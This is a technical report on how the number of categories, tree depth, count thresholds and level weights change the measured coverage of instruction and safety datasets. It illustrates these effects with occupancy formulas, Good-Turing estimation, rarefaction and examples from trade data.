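# How taxonomy granularity and hierarchy depth change measured dataset coverage

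## What it means for a dataset to cover a category

Dataset coverage is the share of a list of topics, tasks or harms that a dataset contains. Language model developers report it for the data they use to teach a model to follow instructions and avoid harm, and auditors report it when they look for gaps in such data. Coverage therefore depends on the list as well as the data.

Suppose a small dataset holds ten requests to a chatbot. Three ask for edits to a paragraph and two for algebra tutoring. The other five ask for a Python function, a picture of a horse, the capital of Peru, a conversation about a breakup, and an explanation of what the chatbot is. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sorts consumer messages into 24 narrow categories and groups those into seven broad topics. All ten requests fit within this scheme.

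| Broad topic | Narrow categories in the topic | Requests in the example | Narrow category reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 5 | 3 | Edit or Critique Provided Text |
| Practical Guidance | 4 | 2 | Tutoring or Teaching |
| Technical Help | 3 | 1 | Computer Programming |
| Multimedia | 3 | 1 | Create an Image |
| Seeking Information | 3 | 1 | Specific Info |
| Self-Expression | 3 | 1 | Relationships and Personal Reflection |
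| Other/Unknown | 3 | 1 | Asking About the Model |

The same ten requests in the dataset cover all seven broad topics (100%) but only seven of the 24 narrow categories (29%).

### The data, and why people audit it

Alignment data comes in several forms. Instruction data pairs a request with a good response. Preference data contains two responses to the same request and a judgement of which is better. Safety prompts are requests, many of them harmful, that developers use to train or test a model's refusals. A project often needs more than one form. *PLLuM* (2025), the report on a family of Polish language models, describes 77,574 training instructions: 38,106 that people wrote or adapted, 33,789 that the developers converted from older structured datasets, and 5,679 that language models generated. For preference training, the developers used a separate set of paired examples that annotators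 had marked for tone, helpfulness and compliance with the task.

People usually want a dataset to be broad because users make many kinds of requests. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) called broad training data crucial for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a model learns from example responses, and said hardly anyone had worked out how to quantify that breadth. *Accelerate Scaling of LLM Finetuning via Quantifying the Coverage and Depth* (2025), a later attempt to do so, starts from a pool of 1,994,253 English instructions assembled to cover the main instruction categories.

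If a safety test set contains no prompts about some harm, a good score on it is no evidence of how a model handles that harm. A gap in safety training data is less clearly a fault, because the model may apply what it learned from neighbouring categories.

### Taxonomies, levels and tags

A taxonomy is a set of categories arranged in levels, in which each narrower category belongs to one broader category. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems organise research papers, formally defines a taxonomy as a rooted tree of category labels and an assignment of each item to a leaf. The root is the whole subject, and a leaf is a category with no subcategories. The branching factor of a category is the number of subcategories directly under it (five for Writing in the table above, three for Technical Help). Depth is the number of levels below the root, which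 is two in the scheme of Chatterji and colleagues. Granularity is how finely a scheme divides its subject, and its simplest measure is the number of categories at the level in use, here seven or 24.

A finer taxonomy is not necessarily deeper. The expert taxonomies that Zhang and colleagues took from 72 survey papers averaged 14.0 categories and a depth of 4.86. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol organised the same papers at its lowest reasoning effort, its trees averaged 28.3 categories and a depth of 3.56.

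Two taxonomies can also have similar top classes but different numbers of leaves. *Shieldstral* (2026) uses one taxonomy of harms for its training data and another for evaluation, and ten top classes correspond between them. The evaluation taxonomy has 12 top classes, each with two or three subcategories, and two leaves per subcategory, for a total of 52 leaves. The training taxonomy has 11 top classes and 73 leaves, spread unevenly because its source datasets differed in granularity. A dataset that filled 26 leaves in each taxonomy would cover 50% of the evaluation taxonomy and 36% of the training taxonomy.

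Tags are looser than taxonomies and need not form a tree. A tag is a short label on an item, usually assigned by a language model and often not chosen from a fixed list. An item can have several tags. Lu and colleagues tagged a pool of 306,044 samples with an average of 4.48 tags each.

### Three quantities called coverage

The literature uses "coverage" in at least three senses. Let K be the number of categories at the chosen level, N the number of items in the dataset, and t the threshold, the minimum number of items a category needs to count as covered. Let p_k be the share of some target distribution, such as real user requests, that falls in category k.

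```
category coverage = (categories with at least t items) / K

item coverage     = (items that fit some category) / N

mass coverage     = sum of p_k over all categories
                    with at least t items
```

Low category coverage means many categories are empty or nearly so. Low item coverage means much of the data fits no category in the scheme, which is at least as much a problem with the scheme as with the dataset. Mass coverage gives little weight to gaps that few users would encounter. In the rest of this report, "coverage" alone means category coverage.

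The same edit to a taxonomy can affect category coverage and item coverage differently. Adding a category that no item in the dataset fits lowers category coverage but doesn't change item coverage. Item coverage rises when the new category fits items that previously had no category.

Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025) use "coverage" in the item sense in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors*. They labelled 487 errors by learners of English under four published taxonomies, and defined coverage as the share of errors assigned at least one defined category rather than "Other". Coverage ranged from 0.160 for a 1974 taxonomy to 0.979 for a 2017 one. The 1974 taxonomy has no categories for spelling, punctuation or orthography, so most of the errors ended up in "Other", although it is detailed elsewhere, with five separate categories for errors with temporal conjunctions.

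Zou and colleagues then merged some categories in each of the four taxonomies, and coverage rose in all of them, by between 0.1 and 2.3 percentage points. Merging alone cannot raise item coverage, because any error that fits the exact union of the old categories already fitted at least one of them. The gain must come from a wider definition, and Zou and colleagues say roughly this when they explain that the parent category included errors its subcategories had left out.

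*ExBind* (2026), a benchmark on the match between visual content and executable code, also uses "taxonomy coverage" in the item sense. It compared a sample of 20 errors from existing tasks with its taxonomy and found that none required a new category. Sixteen of the errors were of a single type, wrong identity, and the other four fell into three other types. Full item coverage is therefore possible even when almost all of a dataset's items fall into one category.

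The unit of counting can differ too. In *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning*, Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy from the labelling schemes of 18 datasets and reported a completeness of 0.99. Completeness here is the share of the datasets' labels that map to at least one class of the taxonomy, and only two labels failed to map. The score does not measure what share of abusive posts fit the taxonomy.

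To measure how much of the taxonomy the datasets fill, Moghaddam and colleagues use soundness rather than the completeness score of 0.99. Soundness is the share of classes with at least one matching label in at least one dataset, and it came to 0.96. This is category coverage at a threshold of one, with labels in place of items. Some classes had no matching label because the researchers wanted the classes to include every possibility. For instance, the datasets had a label for millionaires and billionaires but none for the poor. Broad classes also make completeness easier to reach. The researchers deliberately left national origin undivided, so a label for any nationality counts as mapped.

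Mass coverage needs data from outside the dataset. Chatterji and colleagues did not set out to measure it, but their message shares can serve as a target distribution. Take seven of their narrow categories:

| Narrow category | Share of all messages | In the ten-request dataset? |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring or Teaching | 10.2% | yes |
| How-To Advice | 8.5% | no |
| Computer Programming | 4.2% | yes |
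| Mathematical Calculation | 3.0% | no |
| Relationships and Personal Reflection | 1.9% | yes |
| Data Analysis | 0.4% | no |
| Games and Role Play | 0.4% | no |

Three of these seven categories are covered, so category coverage is 43%. Those three hold 16.3 of the group's 28.6 percentage points, so mass coverage within the group is 57%.

A dataset's mass coverage can change even if the dataset doesn't, because the usage it is measured against changes. Writing fell from 36% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later, so a dataset containing only writing requests would have lost a third of its mass coverage at the topic level. The choice of users matters even more. Programming accounts for 4.2% of the ChatGPT messages, whereas an earlier study that Chatterji and colleagues cite put it at 33% of work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

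### The choices behind a coverage figure

Measuring coverage requires choosing a classification scheme, the level at which to count categories, a coverage threshold, the dataset size, a labeller and weights.

The ten requests showed that the choice of level changes measured coverage. For the same data, a scheme with more categories usually gives a lower percentage. Small decisions within a scheme also affect the percentage. Two of the 24 narrow categories are called "Other" and "Unclear". If an auditor drops them, reasoning that nobody needs training data for "Unclear", the narrow figure rises from 29% to 32%.

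*The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) lists how many of the released Polish instructions fall under each of 31 topics, from four for ecology to 185 for languages. With these counts, we can calculate coverage at different thresholds by counting the topics that meet each one.

| Threshold (items per topic) | Topics covered, out of 31 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 100% |
| 5 | 29 | 94% |
| 10 | 23 | 74% |
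| 20 | 19 | 61% |
| 50 | 12 | 39% |

A threshold of one item is a common and defensible convention, but it hides the long tail of categories that hold very few items each. *GISTBench* (2026), which tests how well language models infer users' interests, counts each of its 325 interest categories as covered if at least one interest maps to it. Nearly every model covers nearly every category by that standard, although about 10% of the categories account for half of all the interests. Builders of training data sometimes set a much higher threshold. *CUA-Gym* (2026), a collection of tasks for agents that operate computers, requires at least 1,000 verified examples for each application.

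Dataset size limits coverage. If each item has one label, N items can cover at most N/t categories. Ten requests could cover at most ten of the 24 narrow categories, or 42%. The limit is higher when items have several tags, which is one reason to be careful when comparing tag-based coverage with single-label coverage.

Which category an item counts towards depends on who or what labels it. *Support or Magnitude?* (2026), a study of how to select instruction data, labels each item by its source dataset and assigns each source dataset to one of nine capability categories. This takes little effort and is perfectly consistent, but it counts a coding question inside a general chat dataset as general chat. Human annotators read the item itself, but they disagree with one another. Among Zou and colleagues' three annotators, average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance,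 ranged from 0.633 to 0.798 depending on the taxonomy.

Category coverage is mass coverage with every p_k equal to 1/K, so the plain percentage implicitly treats every category as equally important. An auditor of safety data might prefer to weight categories by severity, and in a hierarchy the levels can also have their own weights.

### Fixed schemes and tag sets derived from data

A category scheme can be fixed in advance or derived from the data. For a fixed scheme, researchers write the categories before they look at the dataset being audited, listing the topics or harms it should contain. The evaluation taxonomy in *Shieldstral* is an example. For a data-derived scheme, they get the categories from the items through clustering or open tagging. Many schemes mix the two approaches. Moghaddam and colleagues combined conceptual reasoning with existing labels and labelled examples, and the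 training taxonomy in *Shieldstral* consolidates the taxonomies of earlier datasets.

Even when categories are derived from the data, someone chooses how fine they are. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) grouped 295,000 chatbot conversations with k-means, a clustering method in which the user sets the number of clusters in advance. An earlier analysis had used 20 topics, which the researchers found too coarse, so they chose 150.

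The larger difference is in what the denominator can contain. A cluster exists only because some items fell into it, so at a threshold of one the data that produced the clusters covers all of them by construction. Open tagging works the same way. Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT tag a collection of open instruction datasets with no predefined list, and measured each dataset's diversity as its share of the overall tag set. A topic missing from every dataset in the collection has no tag, so its absence doesn't lower any dataset's score. Rare topics can drop out too, because Lu and colleagues discarded every tag with fewer than 20 occurrences, which cut more than 100,000 raw tags to 8,541 before any merging. The denominator also grows with the collection, so adding a dataset full of new topics lowers the coverage of all the others.

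A fixed scheme can show that a topic is missing from every dataset, but only if the people who wrote the scheme thought of that topic. Topics they did not foresee end up in "Other", where item coverage detects them but category coverage does not. Some researchers therefore use both a fixed scheme and clustering. A second paper with the main title *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), on conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applies OpenAI's 24 categories to compare its shares with the published ones, and separately clusters each country's conversations to find topics without a prior list. Only the fixed categories give the four countries a common denominator, because each country has its own set of clusters.

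## How the number of categories changes the percentage

A dataset of fixed size covers a smaller share of a taxonomy as the number of categories grows, even if nobody left a topic out. In probability theory, this is an occupancy problem. Items fall at random into categories, like balls into boxes, and we want to know how many categories end up with at least one item.

### The occupancy formula

Suppose each item falls independently into exactly one of K categories, with probability p_k for category k. If the dataset is a random sample of user requests, this is the same p_k as in the formula for mass coverage.

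If each item independently falls in category k with probability p_k, all N items fall outside it with probability (1 − p_k)^N. The category therefore gets at least one item with probability 1 − (1 − p_k)^N. Adding these probabilities over all K categories gives the expected number of covered categories, and dividing by K gives expected coverage.

```
expected coverage = (1/K) × sum over k of [1 − (1 − p_k)^N]

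if every p_k = 1/K:
expected coverage = 1 − (1 − 1/K)^N  ≈  1 − exp(−N/K)
```

The approximation in the last line works because (1 − 1/K)^K is close to 1/e, or about 0.368, when K is large. In the equal case, coverage therefore depends only on the ratio of items to categories. A thousand items in a thousand categories give about the same coverage as a million items in a million categories.

Both halves of the formula have been used in other fields. *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (Good, 1953) gives the expected number of species missing from a sample of animals as the sum of (1 − p)^N. *A Balls-and-Bins Model of Trade* (Armenter and Koren, 2014) uses the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^N to predict how many kinds of goods each country buys from the United States.

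The table applies the formula to a dataset of 1,000 items.

| Categories (K) | Covered, equal probabilities | Coverage | Covered, probabilities proportional to 1/rank | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 100% | 96 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 632 | 63% | 334 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 952 | 9.5% | 512 | 5.1% |

As the number of categories grows, coverage falls from 100% to below 10% and the number of covered categories rises, although the dataset stays the same size. With 10,000 equally likely categories, few items share a category, so coverage comes close to its maximum of 10%. The same dataset can then accurately be described as having 9.5% coverage or as covering 952 different topics.

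These are averages over many random datasets, but individual datasets stay close to them. With 1,000 equally likely categories, the standard deviation is about ten categories, or one percentage point.

The 1/rank columns assume that the second most common category is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely, and so on. With 1,000 categories, the most common one gets about 13% of the items and the rarest about 0.013%. This rule only illustrates a long tail. Real shares can be more or less skewed, and in a hierarchy they also depend on how unevenly the broad categories divide into narrow ones.

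Skew lowers coverage because more items fall into common categories that are already occupied. Armenter and Koren prove more generally that mixing any set of category probabilities with equal probabilities never lowers the expected number of occupied categories.

### Thresholds, dataset size and several tags per item

The formula above uses a threshold of one item. For a higher threshold t, we need the probability that a category gets at least t items, which is one minus the sum of the probabilities of getting 0 through t − 1 items.

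```
P(category k gets at least t items)
   = 1 − sum for r = 0 to t−1 of  C(N, r) × p_k^r × (1 − p_k)^(N−r)
```

C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the N items fall in the category. In the next table, the dataset stays at 1,000 items and the scheme at 100 categories, so the average category has ten items.

| Threshold | Coverage, equal probabilities | Coverage, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
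| 1 | 100% | 96% |
| 5 | 97% | 46% |
| 10 | 54% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.3% | 9.6% |

When all categories are equally likely, requiring ten items per category instead of one cuts coverage from about 100% to 54%. The counts scatter around ten, so a little under half of the categories have fewer than ten items.

At a threshold of 20, the skewed dataset has higher coverage because its few common categories easily pass 20, while almost none of the even dataset's categories do. Armenter and Koren's result about evenness therefore holds at a threshold of one but can fail at higher thresholds. Two auditors who agree on the scheme and the labels could still rank two datasets in opposite orders if they use different thresholds.

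Dataset size has its largest effect when items are scarce relative to categories. For a scheme of 1,000 categories and a threshold of one:

| Items (N) | Coverage, equal probabilities | Coverage, 1/rank | Mass coverage, 1/rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 33% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 91% | 98% |

At first, nearly every item falls in a new category, but as the dataset grows, most new items fall in categories that are already covered. When all categories are equally likely, 95% coverage takes about three items per category, because the expected share of empty categories is then exp(−3), or about 5%. When the probabilities are proportional to 1/rank, 9% of the categories are still empty even at ten items per category.

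Open tagging has no fixed K. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes*, a mathematical survey, covers the case where the number of boxes is unlimited. The number of occupied boxes then always grows more slowly than the number of balls, because the boxes still empty are less and less likely to receive a ball.

The N in the formula counts independent items, and a dataset may have far fewer of those than rows. Suppose a developer writes 100 seed prompts and fills a file with ten near-copies of each, all in the same category as their seed. With 1,000 equally likely categories, the file's 1,000 items cover about 9.5% of the categories, the same as the 100 seeds alone, while 1,000 independent items would cover about 63%.

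Giving each item several tags raises coverage, which counteracts the effect of adding categories. If each of N items has m different tags out of K equally likely ones, an item lacks a given tag with probability 1 − m/K, so expected coverage is 1 − (1 − m/K)^N, or about 1 − exp(−mN/K). Using four tags per item instead of one therefore raises coverage about as much as collecting four times as many items. With 1,000 items and 1,000 tags, it raises expected coverage from 63% to 98%. With 10,000 tags, the increase is from 9.5% to 33%.

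This expected value depends only on how often each tag occurs overall, even if some tags tend to occur together, because the calculation handles each tag separately. Tags that occur together can, however, make coverage vary more between datasets.

### Mass coverage falls more slowly

In the 1/rank case with 1,000 categories and 1,000 items, the dataset covers 33% of the categories but 79% of the mass. To get expected mass coverage, weight each category's chance of being occupied by its probability:

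```
expected mass coverage = sum over k of  p_k × [1 − (1 − p_k)^N]
```

The 666 or so empty categories make up 21% of the distribution, an average of about 0.03% each, compared with about 0.24% for the covered categories. So if the probabilities match real usage, four in five user requests belong to a category with at least one example, although two in three categories have none.

Mass coverage also depends on granularity, but less strongly than category coverage does. For the same 1,000 items, increasing the number of categories from 100 to 10,000 lowers mass coverage from 99% to 59% and category coverage from 96% to 5%.

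The threshold also has a weaker effect on mass coverage than on the number of categories covered. In one of Good's examples, a sample of American newspaper English contained 43,989 words, of which 6,001 were distinct, counting each inflected form separately. Good estimated that a foreigner who learned all 6,001 would meet an unknown word about 6.7% of the time. If the foreigner learned only the 3,025 that occurred at least twice, the figure would be 11.6%. Raising the threshold from one to two removes about half the categories but only about five percentage points of mass.

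### Estimating the mass a sample has missed

An auditor seldom knows the true frequency of every topic, just as Good did not know that of every English word. The newspaper estimates come from a method now called Good-Turing estimation, because Good credited its central formula to Alan Turing. Let n_1 be the number of categories with exactly one item in a sample of N items.

```
unseen mass  ≈  n_1 / N
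```

This works because the expected unseen mass equals the expected number of singletons in a sample of N + 1 items, divided by N + 1. The expected unseen mass after N items is the sum of p_k × (1 − p_k)^N, which is each category's probability times its chance of being empty. In a sample with one more item, category k contains exactly one item with probability (N + 1) × p_k × (1 − p_k)^N, because any of the N + 1 items could land there while the other N miss. Summing this over all categories gives the expected number of singletons, which is N + 1 times the expected unseen mass. The only approximation is using the number of singletons in the actual sample in place of the expected number in the slightly larger one.

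The 1/rank example can be used to check the estimate. A dataset of 1,000 items drawn from 1,000 categories has about 209 singletons on average, so the estimate is 20.9%, which agrees with the 21% calculated from the known probabilities.

The unseen mass is also the expected number of new categories the next item will add. In this example, another hundred items would add about 20 new categories. For larger additions, *The number of new species covered when a sample is increased* deals with the expected mass coverage and the expected number of distinct species in a second sample of a different size.

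Estimating how many categories are missing is much harder than estimating their combined share of observations. Good analysed 385 chess games published in the *British Chess Magazine* in 1951, counting two openings as the same only if the first six moves matched in order. The games contained 174 distinct openings, 126 of which occurred once. The fraction 126/385, or 33%, estimates the share of future games with an opening not in the sample, so a player who learned all 174 would recognise the opening in about 67% of future games. Good also fitted a curve that implied 1,132 distinct openings in total, but warned that the sample was too small for that figure to be relied on. If the total were right, the sample would have covered 15% of all distinct openings.

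Efron and Thisted (1976) met the same problem when they estimated how many words Shakespeare knew. His works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 occur only once. They derived a lower bound of about 35,000 additional words and stated that no upper bound is possible. Any number of categories can be missing from a sample if they are rare enough. For an open-ended set of topics, then, whoever measures category coverage has to choose the denominator, because it cannot be determined from the data.

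Good-Turing estimation requires a random sample, and Good notes that the results become more applicable as n_1 grows. Cleaning the data first can ruin the estimate. A tag list with its rare tags removed, like that of Lu and colleagues, has no singletons, so the formula would estimate the unseen mass as zero. The estimate also applies only to the source of the sample. If a dataset consists of prompts written by contractors, n_1/N estimates how often the contractors' next prompt would open a new category, which may have little to do with what users ask.

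### Comparing samples of different sizes

Two datasets from the same source can have different coverage simply because one is larger. In the 1/rank case, 10,000 items reach 908 of 1,000 categories and 1,000 items reach 334, though both sets are drawn from the same range of topics.

Ecologists correct for this with rarefaction. As Gotelli and Chao (2013) define it, rarefaction thins a sample by drawing random subsets, so that comparisons rest on a common number of individuals. In practice nobody has to draw the subsets, because there is a formula for the average. If category k has x_k of the N items, then:

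```
expected categories in a random subset of m items
   = sum over k of  [1 − C(N − x_k, m) / C(N, m)]
```

The fraction is the chance that all m items come from outside category k. Reducing the 10,000-item dataset to 1,000 items would leave it with about 334 categories, and the apparent difference in breadth would disappear.

Samples of equal size can still mislead when the sources have different numbers of categories. Suppose one source has 100 equally likely categories and another has 1,000. A sample of 100 items reaches 63 categories in the first and 95 in the second, so the second looks 1.5 times as broad when it is ten times as broad. This happens because 100 items cover 63% of the first source's mass but under 10% of the second's. If we instead draw from each source until the sample covers 63% of the mass, we need about 100 items from the first and 1,000 from the second. The samples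 then contain 63 and 632 categories, which is the correct ratio.

Chao and Jost (2012), in *Coverage-based rarefaction and extrapolation*, proposed comparing samples in this second way. Their "sample coverage" is mass coverage in the sense used here, with the sampled community as the target distribution. They estimate it with a refinement of Good-Turing that also uses n_2, the number of categories with exactly two items. *Rarefaction and Standardization*, a guide to software for these methods, gives the formula:

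```
estimated mass coverage
   = 1 − (n_1/N) × [(N−1) × n_1] / [(N−1) × n_1 + 2 × n_2]
```

Chao and Jost apply the method to beetles from two forest sites in Osa, Costa Rica. The old-growth sample had 237 beetles, and 84 of its 112 species occurred once. The second-growth sample had 976 beetles and 140 species.

| Basis of comparison | Old-growth species | Second-growth species | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
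| Full samples (237 and 976 beetles) | 112 | 140 | 0.80 |
| Equal size (237 beetles each) | 112 | 70 | 1.60 |
| Equal mass coverage of 65% (237 and 56 beetles) | 112 | 31 | 3.58 |

The second-growth site looks richer in the full samples, but the old-growth site looks richer when the samples are the same size. At equal mass coverage, the ratio of old-growth to second-growth richness more than doubles again, because the full second-growth sample covered 93% of its community's mass and the full old-growth sample covered 65%.

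The correction matters less when both samples are nearly complete. In Chao and Jost's second example, a woodland sample had 2,482 birds of 69 species and a heath sample had 1,295 birds of 40 species. Both had a mass coverage of about 99.5%, so the raw species counts were comparable, with a ratio of 1.73. Cutting the woodland sample to 1,295 birds would have lowered the ratio to 1.55.

The abstract of the same work claims, based on such examples, that the method gives less biased comparisons with less sampling effort and discards less data than equal-size rarefaction. The last claim fails for the beetle comparison, which at 65% mass coverage uses 56 of the 976 second-growth beetles, while equal sizes would use 237. Extrapolating the smaller sample saves some of that data but widens the errors.

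Two alignment datasets with equal mass coverage sample their own sources equally thoroughly, but those sources may be narrow. A dataset could cover 99% of the mass of coding prompts and contain no other kind of prompt. Comparing datasets also requires labelling them in the same way with the same taxonomy, because rarefaction doesn't correct for differences between taxonomies.

### Empty cells in trade data

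Armenter and Koren used the occupancy formula to test how many gaps in a real dataset could be due to sparse data alone. In 2005 the United States recorded about 22 million export shipments across 8,867 product categories and 229 destination countries. Of the just over two million possible combinations of product and country, 82% had no shipments. Economists had proposed explanations for such gaps, such as fixed exporting costs that make small trade flows unprofitable.

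The balls-and-bins model uses none of these theories. It takes the number of shipments each country received and assigns each shipment to a product category at random, with probabilities equal to the categories' shares of total US exports. In the model, Canada and Equatorial Guinea therefore have the same probability of buying from each category and differ only in their number of shipments, which is 7.3 million for Canada and 2,641 for Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea was the median buyer, and its shipments could fill at most 30% of the product categories.

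| Product categories | Empty cells in the data | Empty cells in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | 16% | 10% |
| 97 | 36% | 23% |
| 1,244 | 66% | 52% |
| 5,182 | 79% | 68% |
| 8,867 | 82% | 72% |

For the same shipments, 16% of cells are empty at the broadest level and 82% at the narrowest. Random assignment reproduces most of this increase. It produces almost 90% as many empty cells as the data at the narrowest level, but only about 60% as many at the two broadest. An empty cell in a broad category is therefore better evidence of a real absence than an empty cell in a narrow one.

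Skew affects coverage here, as in the 1/rank example. When Armenter and Koren made all 8,867 categories equally likely, the share of empty cells in their model fell from 72% to 57%. Some of the skew comes from the classification itself. Of the 100 largest product categories, 72 were catch-alls with words such as "other" or "parts" in their descriptions, compared with 13 of the 100 smallest. Prompt taxonomies with a large "Other" category are skewed in the same way.

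The model predicts that 74% of US manufacturing firms should export, but only 18% do. Sparse data cannot explain that gap, so something else must keep firms out of foreign markets. An auditor could likewise use the model to calculate how many empty categories to expect from a dataset's size, then look for other causes where the real number is far higher.

The results depend on what counts as one ball. Armenter and Koren had no shipment counts for individual firms, so they treated every $36,000 of a firm's exports as one shipment. Blum, Claro and Horstmann (2016), in a comment on *A Balls-and-Bins Model of Trade*, objected that shipment size varies with firm size. They found that with actual shipment sizes, the model could no longer reproduce the data on firms that sell a single product to a single country. Armenter and Koren (2016) rejected the claim that their method was inappropriate and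 replied that the comment was itself a good use of the model, since it had found an interesting pattern in the data. The table above is more reliable because it uses counted shipments. For conversation data, the equivalent choice is whether to count conversations or messages.

### What an empty category leaves open

Armenter and Koren distinguish a sample zero, a cell that could have had shipments but happened to get none, from a fundamental zero, a cell that could never have had any. The two are hard to tell apart by counting empty cells. When they made shipments impossible in the smallest half of all cells, the predicted share of empty cells rose only from 72.1% to 72.8%, because nearly all of those cells would have been empty anyway.

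Likewise, an empty category in a dataset of prompts can mean either that users never raise the topic or that the sample happened to miss it. If a category makes up 0.3% of the source, about 5% of datasets with 1,000 independent items will contain no examples of it. A service with a million requests a day would get 3,000 requests in that category daily.

The model also doesn't measure whether an empty category matters, because it includes only probabilities and counts, not how severe a harm is or how well a language model handles a topic it has no examples of. A harm that accounts for one request in a million will be missing from 99.9% of random samples of 1,000 requests, but it may still be the one a developer most needs to test. The developer can write prompts for it deliberately, but the occupancy formula then no longer describes the dataset, because the items no longer fall into categories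 at random.

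## How hierarchy depth and level weights change the percentage

The occupancy formula treats categories as a flat list. In a taxonomy, narrow categories are subdivisions of broad ones, so coverage at one level limits coverage at the next. These limits hold whether or not a dataset's items fall into categories at random.

Take a tree with three top categories, A, B and C, and two datasets, X and Y.

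| Top category | Leaves | Leaves X covers | Leaves Y covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 3 | 14 |
| Total | 20 | 8 | 15 |

X covers all three top categories (100%) but only 40% of the leaves. Y covers two of the three top categories (67%) and 75% of the leaves. Measuring coverage at the leaves instead of the top level therefore lowers X's percentage and raises Y's.

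### What splitting does to coverage

Suppose we split every category at one level into one or more subcategories. We count a category as empty if it has fewer items than the threshold. A subcategory's items are a subset of its parent's, so every subcategory of an empty parent is also empty. Each empty parent has at least one subcategory, and no two parents share one, so the number of empty categories cannot fall. In the example, it rises from zero to 12 for X and from one to five for Y.

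Suppose every parent category has the same number of subcategories, b. If the dataset covers c of K parents, all the subcategories it covers lie under those c parents. It can therefore cover at most b × c of the b × K subcategories, a share of c/K, so coverage cannot rise when measured over subcategories instead of parents.

This limit disappears when parents have different numbers of subcategories. Coverage after the split is then a product of three terms:

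```
coverage after the split
   = (c / K)
   × (mean branching factor of covered parents
        / mean branching factor of all parents)
   × (share of the covered parents' subcategories
        that are covered)

X:  1.00 × 1.00 × 0.40 = 0.40
Y:  0.67 × 1.35 × 0.83 = 0.75
```

Only the middle term can exceed one. Y's coverage rises because its covered parents, B and C, average nine leaves each, compared with 6.7 across all three parents. This more than offsets the three leaves Y lacks within them.

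Anyone who writes a taxonomy can therefore raise a dataset's coverage by dividing the topics the dataset contains and leaving the others whole. If a dataset covers one of two categories, splitting the covered one into nine filled leaves raises coverage from 50% to 90%. This can also happen by accident when software builds the taxonomy from data. *ATLAS* (Lu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used language models to build a taxonomy of 54,387 software repositories on GitHub. One of the taxonomy's top categories has 27 subcategories and another has 16. The paper also describes an earlier method, TaxoAdapt, that expands a taxonomy where items are dense. A dataset similar to the one used to build such a taxonomy will tend to have its items in the finely divided areas.

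If a category needs only one item to count as covered, splitting it into subcategories cannot reduce the number of covered categories, as long as every item fits one of the subcategories. With a higher threshold, the number can fall. For example, a parent with ten items meets a threshold of ten, but two subcategories with five items each do not. Some items may also be left in the parent category. In *ATLAS*, 23 of the 54,387 repositories never reached a leaf. In a smaller test without the step that revises categories after failed classifications, 296 of 2,001 repositories did not reach one.

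The result about empty categories depends on each category having one parent. *Evaluation Measures for Hierarchical Classification* (Kosmopoulos, Partalas and colleagues, 2013) also covers hierarchies where a category can have several parents. If two empty parents share one empty subcategory and have no others, the number of empty categories falls from two to one at the next level down.

The labels must also be consistent between levels. If a language model labels each level separately, it can put an item in a leaf under top category A but also in top category B, so the leaf's items are no longer a subset of its parent's. Building the upper levels from the lower ones avoids this, but only if the links between levels are correct. *From Tags to Trees* (2026), which groups the tags of instruction data into a tree, reports that its hierarchical clustering is 98% accurate at the cluster level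 and 96% accurate at the instance level.

### Equal leaves or equal parents

Most ways of scoring a tree with a single number give each leaf a weight. Let x_l be 1 if leaf l is covered and 0 otherwise. Let L be the number of leaves, P the number of parents, and b_l the number of leaves that share leaf l's parent, including l.

```
weighted coverage = sum over leaves of  w_l × x_l
                    (the weights w_l add up to 1)

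equal leaves:    w_l = 1 / L
equal parents:   w_l = 1 / (P × b_l)
```

If we weight every leaf equally, X's coverage is 40% and Y's is 75%. If we instead weight every top category equally, by averaging the leaf coverage within each one, X's coverage is 73% and Y's is 42%. Each leaf in A then has 16.7% of the total weight and each leaf in C has 2.2%, so one leaf in A counts as much as 7.5 leaves in C.

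Researchers who evaluate classifiers face a similar choice between a micro-average, which gives every observation the same weight, and a macro-average, which gives every class the same weight (*Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, 2023). In a taxonomy, the leaves correspond to observations and the parents to classes.

Weighting leaves equally is the right choice if each leaf is a separate thing the model must learn or a tester must check. Fifteen kinds of fraud that need fifteen different refusals are more work than two kinds of self-harm request, so fraud should count for more in the score. The score also doesn't depend on how the leaves are grouped, so moving a leaf to another parent doesn't change it.

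DataEval's *Identify gaps in a labeled dataset*, a tutorial for data-auditing software, uses this weighting on a small image dataset. The tree has ten leaves and the dataset has examples of eight, so leaf coverage is 80%. The missing leaves, horse and frog, each lower coverage by ten points, although horse is one of four mammals and frog is the only amphibian. If we instead gave equal weight to the six categories directly above the leaves, the missing frog would lower coverage by 17 points and the missing horse by four, but the total would hardly change, at 79%. The software also lists amphibian separately as an empty branch, which is more useful to a data collector than either total. It compares each leaf with an even share of the 2,130 images, which is 213, and flags the bird class because it has only 30.

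Weighting parents equally makes more sense if the number of leaves mostly reflects how much attention the taxonomy's writers gave each area, or how finely their sources divided it, as in the training taxonomy of *Shieldstral*. Suppose someone splits every leaf of C in two, and both halves of every covered leaf have items. With equal leaf weights, X falls from 40% to 31% and Y rises from 75% to 83%. With equal parent weights, X stays at 73% and Y at 42%.

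If subcategories divide their parent's weight among themselves, splitting a category cannot raise weighted coverage. The covered subcategories all lie under covered parents, so their combined weight cannot exceed the weight of those parents. Y's coverage can rise from 67% to 75% only because C's share of the weight grows from a third at the top level to three quarters at the leaf level.

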